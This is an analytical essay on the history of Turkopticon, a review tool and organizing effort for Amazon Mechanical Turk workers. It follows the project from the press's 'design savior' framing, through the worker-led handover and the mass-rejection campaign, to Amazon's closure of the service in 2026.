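In 2014, Irani and Silberman cited press coverage as a sign that Turkopticon's criticism was getting through. Two years later, in *Stories We Tell About Labor*, they argued that much of this coverage had worked against the people it was about.

Irani and Silberman count 15 news articles about Turkopticon between 2009 and 2015. Turkers followed these closely on their forums, and one of them pointed out that the articles all told the same story, in which technologists had created a digital sweatshop, other technologists (the makers of Turkopticon) had come to fix it, and the workers in between were dopes. Irani and Silberman call this the "design savior complex," by analogy with criticism of white saviors in international development. One headline called their browser extension "Union 2.0," although some workers disliked unions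 and others already treated the forum Turker Nation as an informal one.

Kristy Milland, who ran the forum Turker Nation, noticed another problem. Journalists had used informal surveys by Turkopticon's makers to report that Turkers earned $1 to $2 an hour, expecting readers to be appalled. Some readers instead learned that they could get work done cheaply on AMT, and signed up as requesters expecting to pay very little. Nobody seems to have counted these new requesters, but Turker Nation invited requesters to introduce themselves, so Milland was well placed to notice them.

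Journalists who portrayed workers as helpless also missed what the workers had built. In 2013 Turkopticon's makers discovered that a Turker called Miku had been copying the reviews to a mirror site so that people could read them when the main site was too slow. Many Turkers already knew about it. The mirror required no login, so Google could index the reviews. One academic found them in a search for their own name and filed a formal complaint with the makers' university.

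Another Turker, Tjololo, wrote Great HIT Export, a script that turned a task's details and its requester's Turkopticon ratings into a post for a worker forum. This let workers use the ratings while discussing jobs with people they knew. Users could display the scores as rows of radiation symbols or hammers and sickles. Other versions soon followed, including one that left Turkopticon out. Turkopticon's makers had no part in these scripts and learned of Great HIT Export in 2014, when a worker showed it to them.

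A startup made much the same assumption as the journalists when it offered to buy Turkopticon from Irani and Silberman. They refused because the site would have been worthless without its reviews, and the workers who wrote them were not part of the deal. Their refusal was consistent with their criticism of the press, but the two designers made the decision alone and still controlled a site whose value came mostly from workers.

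### Who gets paid for it

Irani and Silberman wanted workers to get more credit, in the spirit of the essay's praise for repair, but they had come to think that "showing the creativity is not enough." Recognizing maintenance and workers' inventiveness helps to show where value comes from but does not explain who gets paid for it.

Turkers did unpaid work that kept AMT running, such as telling requesters about broken tasks and teaching one another to use tools. Amazon and the requesters benefited from this work whether or not anyone called it creative. Irani and Silberman propose following the work up a supply chain to explain where the money went. They imagine a Turker who lives with their parents and translates English phrases into Italian for a startup. The startup pays by volume, so it pays nothing for the parents' support or for the love of Italian poetry that made the worker good at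 the job. Investors then value the startup as a software company, at a higher multiple than they would give a translation agency.

The example is hypothetical, and the paper has no figures on how much startups gain this way, but it does expose a weakness in the 2014 essay. Irani and Silberman argued there that maintainers got too little credit, and seemed to assume that more credit would improve their position. But companies that profit from unpaid skill can praise it without paying for it. The correction doesn't dispute the earlier claim that Turkopticon needed constant upkeep. It adds that valuing upkeep will not by itself change who gets the money.

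Irani and Silberman also changed how they worked. They told journalists they would cooperate on a story only if the journalist also spoke to workers, and they described Turkopticon as a small part of a larger system of forums. When Scott Klemmer, who taught an online design course, asked them to appear as experts on the ethical use of AMT, they sent him to workers instead, and Rochelle LaPlante, a forum moderator, gave the interview. They began citing workers' writing as expert work rather than as data. Several researchers pooled funds to bring a Turker to the 2014 CHI conference, where attendance cost at least $500.

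These measures changed who spoke for Turkers but gave them no new way to act together. The forums had different cultures and sometimes split after conflicts, and many workers feared losing their accounts if they spoke out. In 2014, Irani and other researchers worked with Turkers to develop Dynamo, a separate platform for collective campaigns. In one of the first campaigns, Milland organized workers to write letters to Jeff Bezos asking him to see them as people rather than as computation. *The Atlantic* and the *Financial Times* covered the campaign, this time with Turkers as the organizers. Irani and Silberman report no concession from Amazon.

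Dynamo could also link a user's account to a real AMT worker account, which Turkopticon could not do. Turkopticon's users wanted to adopt this technique because it could have stopped requesters from reviewing themselves. In November 2015, Ali Alkhatib, a Dynamo developer, told Silberman and Irani that Amazon had disabled it.

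## 2019 to 2026: Workers take over, and Mechanical Turk closes

After ten years of running Turkopticon, Irani was disappointed. In *From Software to Worker Organizing*, a chapter released in December 2025, she writes that workers' reviews of employers "had not seeded a spontaneous emergence of organized struggle." The volunteers who maintained the site kept burning out. Amazon had not fixed the problems workers described in their reviews. In effect, it had left Turkopticon and the forums to make repairs and care for workers, without asking or paying them. Silberman had told IG Metall in 2013 that Amazon left problems to "the community," and this was still true. Irani writes that she was tired of Amazon exploiting her work to keep a harmful system going.

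This is strong evidence against the essay's hope that repairing a shared tool would build solidarity, though it doesn't quite refute it, since the small core of people who maintained the site may well have grown closer. Silberman and Irani put the site's traffic in early 2016 at about 20,000 visitors a month, compared with about 1,000 reviewers. (Irani writes in her chapter that 20,000 workers a month wrote reviews at the peak, probably confusing the two numbers.) Most users only read the reviews, and a worker can read a warning about a bad employer without talking to another worker.

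Sherry Stanley, who later became the first Turker to lead Turkopticon's organizing, started on AMT mostly alone. She joined a small Facebook group for beginners who hoped to make five dollars a day, then found a larger group with a daily thread of well-paying HITs. She compared it to having an office crew. A smaller group that split off from the larger one grew to more than 2,300 members. Her story is only one example, but it supports the suspicion that the forums did more to create ties among Turkers than maintaining Turkopticon did.

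The makers had tried to reduce the burden on volunteers. Some time after January 2016 they released a test version of Turkopticon 2, which replaced most of the disputed scores with factual questions, as people on the mailing list had proposed. Turkopticon told users that the aim was to reduce quarrels between reviewers and work for moderators. But the new site itself required more unpaid work. A programmer called Kai donated most of the programming time, and the old site kept running, which left two sites to maintain.

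### The handover

In 2019 Irani found a substantial grant to reorganize the project. She planned to rebuild the software so that workers could maintain it themselves, and to hire an organizer to build a stronger community of volunteers. She and Silberman then invited every worker who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops about its future, including what would happen when the two of them could no longer maintain it.

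Forty workers had taken part by the end, and several stayed on to form a core committee with some allies. Together they changed Irani's plan and spent the money meant for an organizer on training Turkers and allies to organize, because Turkers best understood the habits of a workforce scattered around the world that met online. The Employee Rights Center, a worker center in San Diego, mentored the new organizers and handled payments to workers, which the university was poorly set up to do. Irani and other allies stayed involved, but only Turkers could vote on key decisions.

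Forty people were a tiny share of Turkopticon's users, but many more than the handful who had run it before. The new rules also dealt with the makers' own complaint that a few technical people held all the power. Contributing to Turkopticon had put these workers within reach of an organizer, but it took a grant, a facilitator and an invitation to bring them together.

The committee agreed that its mission was to make AMT work "a good job" and improve conditions for all workers. It left Turkers to decide what a good job was. Its members came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Venezuela, and they promised not to help one group of workers at another's expense.

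They also put off deciding whether to become a union. US antitrust law treats independent contractors as separate businesses, so if Turkers had agreed on a minimum price for their work, somebody could have accused them of price fixing. They could have tried to establish that they were employees, but Irani notes that such cases can take years or even decades. Turkers also worked for many requesters through one platform, which made their legal position more complicated than that of Uber drivers. But they could immediately start a campaign to change Amazon's rules.

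Even that cost workers money, because they weren't paid for the hours they spent organizing. The committee explained this in an appeal for donations and asked better-paid technology workers to give regularly. It hoped to depend less on foundations, whose money can come with political limits. In the meantime, the upkeep had to be paid for with a grant and donations from sympathizers.

### Three attempts at worker-run software

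The committee moved Turkopticon from the university's servers to servers it controlled. Keeping the software running was harder, and Irani describes two failures before she found an arrangement that worked.

Irani began by recruiting two Turkers who wanted to learn HTML and other code for web pages, with a master's student in computer science as their tutor. They soon found that the visible pages were a small part of the system. It also included a server, an operating system and network software, all using different languages and protocols that take years to learn. She blames a society that trains a few people as engineers for industry and leaves everybody else dependent on them. Although this was a small trial, a larger group would have faced much the same problem.

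Next she hired two undergraduates to see whether off-the-shelf tools could replace the custom code. They tried WordPress, a website publishing tool, and Airtable, an online database that users can arrange without programming. Irani reports that the cheap publishing platforms mostly suited online shops and people selling content, rather than a shared database of employers. Airtable was flexible enough but cost too much.

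In the end, the committee recruited volunteer software engineers who took direction from workers, which Irani calls "solidarity software engineering." Some of the engineers came from the Tech Workers Coalition, a group that organizes across the technology industry. In a 2021 newsletter, the committee told Turkers about the new team and said it hoped they were "seeing more system stability now."

The arrangement gave workers control over the engineers' work for the first time, but it did not let them repair the system themselves. It still relied on volunteers, who could burn out as the earlier ones had. The essay had praised the people who do repairs but said little about how hard they are to replace. Irani's first two attempts suggest that this difficulty was one of Turkopticon's main weaknesses.

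### The campaign against mass rejections

In 2020 the committee surveyed Turkers about what they most wanted to change. It was looking for something nearly everyone agreed on, because questions like what the minimum wage should be tended to start fights. The overwhelming majority of respondents thought Amazon needed to stop mass rejections, in which a requester rejects a large batch of work at once. Stanley had done about 80 simple HITs for one requester and later found more than 80 rejections on her dashboard. Neither the requester nor Amazon replied to her.

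Turkopticon's *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, a petition published in 2021, made two demands of AMT's managers:

- limit how many rejections could count against a worker's approval rate when a requester rejected all work, for example to ten a day
- consult a coalition of worker forums about other improvements

The petition accepted that requesters sometimes had to reject work, because "there are bad workers." Under the cap, requesters could still have refused payment for every task in a batch, but the damage to a worker's approval rate would have been limited. Turkopticon argued that requesters would benefit too, since workers would be less afraid to try new requesters.

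On 19 August 2022, a requester called AI Insights posted more than 70,000 tasks that each paid a penny and took a click or two. According to Turkopticon, batches like this also appealed to newer workers because they were a good way to raise an approval rate. AI Insights rejected every task shortly after workers submitted it.

By then AMT displayed an approval rate for requesters too, roughly as Silberman had asked in 2013. In this case the rate misled people, because AI Insights's 99 percent came from a single batch of work it had accepted about a month earlier. According to Turkopticon's *Newsletter 27* (2023), where the organizer Krystal Kauffman gives the fullest account of the case, workers started on the tasks right away.

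The whole batch was worth only about $700. One worker told Turkopticon that the requester could keep the money, which in their case was $1.31, if somebody would just repair their rating. At a penny each, $1.31 is 131 tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that this worker had started with 500 approved tasks and no rejections:

- With all 131 rejections counted, the approval rate falls to 500/631, or 79.2%.
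- With only ten counted, it falls to 500/510, or 98.0%.

The cap would have kept this worker eligible for most work. But the petition applied it only when a requester rejected everything, so a requester might have escaped it by approving a handful of tasks. Turkopticon later described the demand as a limit of ten a day, without that condition. That version would have been harder to evade, but it would also have protected a worker who submitted a thousand junk answers in an afternoon.

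Kauffman writes that several Amazon representatives privately told Turkopticon that AI Insights had rejected the work unfairly because of an error in its task's code. One of them asked whether the organizers knew the new name AI Insights was using. Kauffman points out that rejecting work without good cause broke AMT's terms of service. Amazon still refused to restore workers' approval rates or compensate them.

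Amazon said it could not undo the rejections, and its documentation did say that nobody could reverse a rejection after 30 days. But more than 40 days after the incident, a few workers found that theirs had been reversed. The reversals stopped the same day. Turkopticon asked affected workers to fill in a form, and 35 of them reported a total of 3,639 rejected tasks. Turkopticon's *Amazon, we need some answers* reports that only four of these workers had any rejections reversed, covering 121 tasks. That is 3.3 percent of the reported tasks, close to the four-point rise in AI Insights' displayed approval rate, from 5 to 9 percent, so the responses are probably representative even though workers chose whether to respond.

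Turkopticon never found out whether Amazon or the requester had made the reversals. At a meeting in March 2023, an Amazon engineer promised to look into a possible solution. When the organizers asked for news some weeks later, Amazon replied that it was "not able to make any retroactive changes." That explanation is hard to accept, because late reversals were technically possible, whoever had made them. Amazon may not have wanted to start ruling on disputes between requesters and workers, but it didn't give Turkopticon that reason.

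Nearly everything known about these talks comes from Turkopticon's side, including Irani's chapter. She raised the money and helped start the committee, and she says she left out details that could put organizers at a disadvantage. Krista Pawloski, one of the organizers' leaders, recalled that they collected a few thousand signatures. They also brought a Turker who could no longer work on AMT to meet Amazon's staff. Irani openly reports that after three years Amazon had met neither demand, and workers' ruined approval rates had not been restored. She thinks the campaign still strengthened workers' relationships and taught them a lot about how Amazon operates. Both seem likely, but she offers no measure of either.

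### Suspended accounts

The organizers had more success with individual cases. Amazon suspended accounts that its software flagged as suspicious, often without explaining why, and suspended workers could lose access to money they had already earned. In *Algorithms of Suspicion*, Irani (2026) traces many of these suspensions to Amazon's rule that each account belong to one person. Under this rule, Amazon suspended workers in India who shared an account because it had rejected their own applications, as well as people who had done nothing wrong.

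In one such case, Amazon suspended a mother and son who both worked from her home and so shared an internet address. It had assumed that one person was using two accounts to take the same academic survey twice. Amazon reinstated the mother only after Turkopticon's organizers took the case to a manager, and it gave her a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings. Irani suggests that platforms should estimate lost wages from a worker's past earnings and pay that amount, plus compensation for the distress and the time spent getting the account back.

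Amazon also suspended workers in larger waves. In May 2024 it locked out dozens at once, apparently over problems with their Amazon Payments accounts. Computer Weekly reports that the problem had seemed isolated until workers in Turkopticon compared their experiences. The organizers told journalists and, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out*, began raising money for a mutual aid fund for the affected workers.

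Pawloski says Turkopticon helped more than 1,000 workers with mistaken suspensions. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many workers it suspended in total, so outsiders can't calculate what share got help. But a 2020 study that Irani cites estimated that about 30,000 people worked on AMT in a given month, so 1,000 is a substantial number.

Turkopticon also sent Amazon a weekly report on requesters with low approval rates, and answered questions about tax forms and requesters' accounts. A platform would normally do much of this work itself, and Irani had wanted to stop doing Amazon's work for it. The handover put workers in charge of the help, gave them regular contact with Amazon's staff, and used donations to pay for some of their time. But Turkopticon was still doing Amazon's work, because it gave Amazon a complaints service that other people paid for.

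### Beyond Mechanical Turk

By 2024 many Turkers also worked on other platforms, and AMT was no longer the main place where companies bought this kind of labor. That May, Turkopticon's *Breaking News*, also by Kauffman, announced that the group would try to help data workers everywhere while continuing its campaign against mass rejections.

Turkopticon's organizers joined the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project supported by the Distributed AI Research Institute in which data workers research their own conditions. Its contributors included content moderators in Kenya, Syrian refugees in Lebanon who labeled data, and a worker who studied what it meant for Turkers to be paid in gift cards. The organizers also spoke at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and sent comments to the White House's science and technology office. Irani notes that these places might earlier have invited an academic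 like her to speak about Turkers.

The new aim suited the organization better than it suited the software, which worked on Amazon's pages but not on other companies' sites. In June 2026, Turkopticon still described its mission on its homepage as improving conditions for people on AMT.

### The closure

A few weeks later, Amazon began winding AMT down. In early July 2026 it announced that it would take no new customers from 30 July. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* that Amazon said in its notice that "existing users will not be impacted." But on 25 August news broke that Amazon would close the whole service on 30 September.

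Amazon said only that it had decided to close Mechanical Turk after assessing its services. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the yellow banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she met were hearing about it from one another in online groups and forums. Kauffman is an organizer who spends a lot of time with forum users, so she was likely to meet people who had heard the news there. Even so, Turkers had to pass on the news of their own platform's closure, much as they had always passed on warnings about requesters. On 27 August, Amazon sent a bulk email that thanked people for "helping shape the crowdsourcing space" and asked them to update their payment details.

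Workers had about five weeks to find other income. Requesters could approve submissions and pay bonuses until 30 October. AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026) reported that transaction records would stay available until 28 January 2027. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* noted that Amazon had not said whether it would offer workers anything. European Union countries had until December 2026 to bring in rules on platform workers' employment status and management by algorithm, which was too late to help AMT workers.

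It is hard to say how many people lost income they needed. Kauffman writes of hundreds of thousands of workers, and AMT once had more than 500,000 sign-ups. But the 2020 estimate of monthly workers was much lower, and the platform had declined since. Some of the remaining workers depended on it, as Kauffman had when illness forced her to work from home. Schlosser (2026), in *‘Losing a piece of my life’*, describes nostalgia and anxiety on workers' forums the day before AMT closed.

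Pawloski had started on AMT in 2008, tagging photos while on maternity leave. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published in *In These Times* on 16 October, she calls the closure "bittersweet, but not unexpected," since Amazon had been quietly withdrawing for years. Dozens of Turkers contacted her when they heard about the closure. She says that Turkopticon helped people with payments and suspended accounts until the end, and that it now also supports data workers on other platforms. This is some early evidence for the essay's prediction that the relationships would outlast the software, although two weeks is a short time and Pawloski was one of the people most likely to stay.

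The closure also ended the mass-rejection campaign, because workers no longer had approval rates on AMT to protect. Turkopticon had by then collected more than half a million reviews. They are of little use to workers on other platforms, because many requesters used pseudonyms and a Turker may not recognize the same employer there. No one seems to have announced whether the site will stay up, whether anyone will archive the reviews, or whether the organizers plan a similar tool for other platforms.
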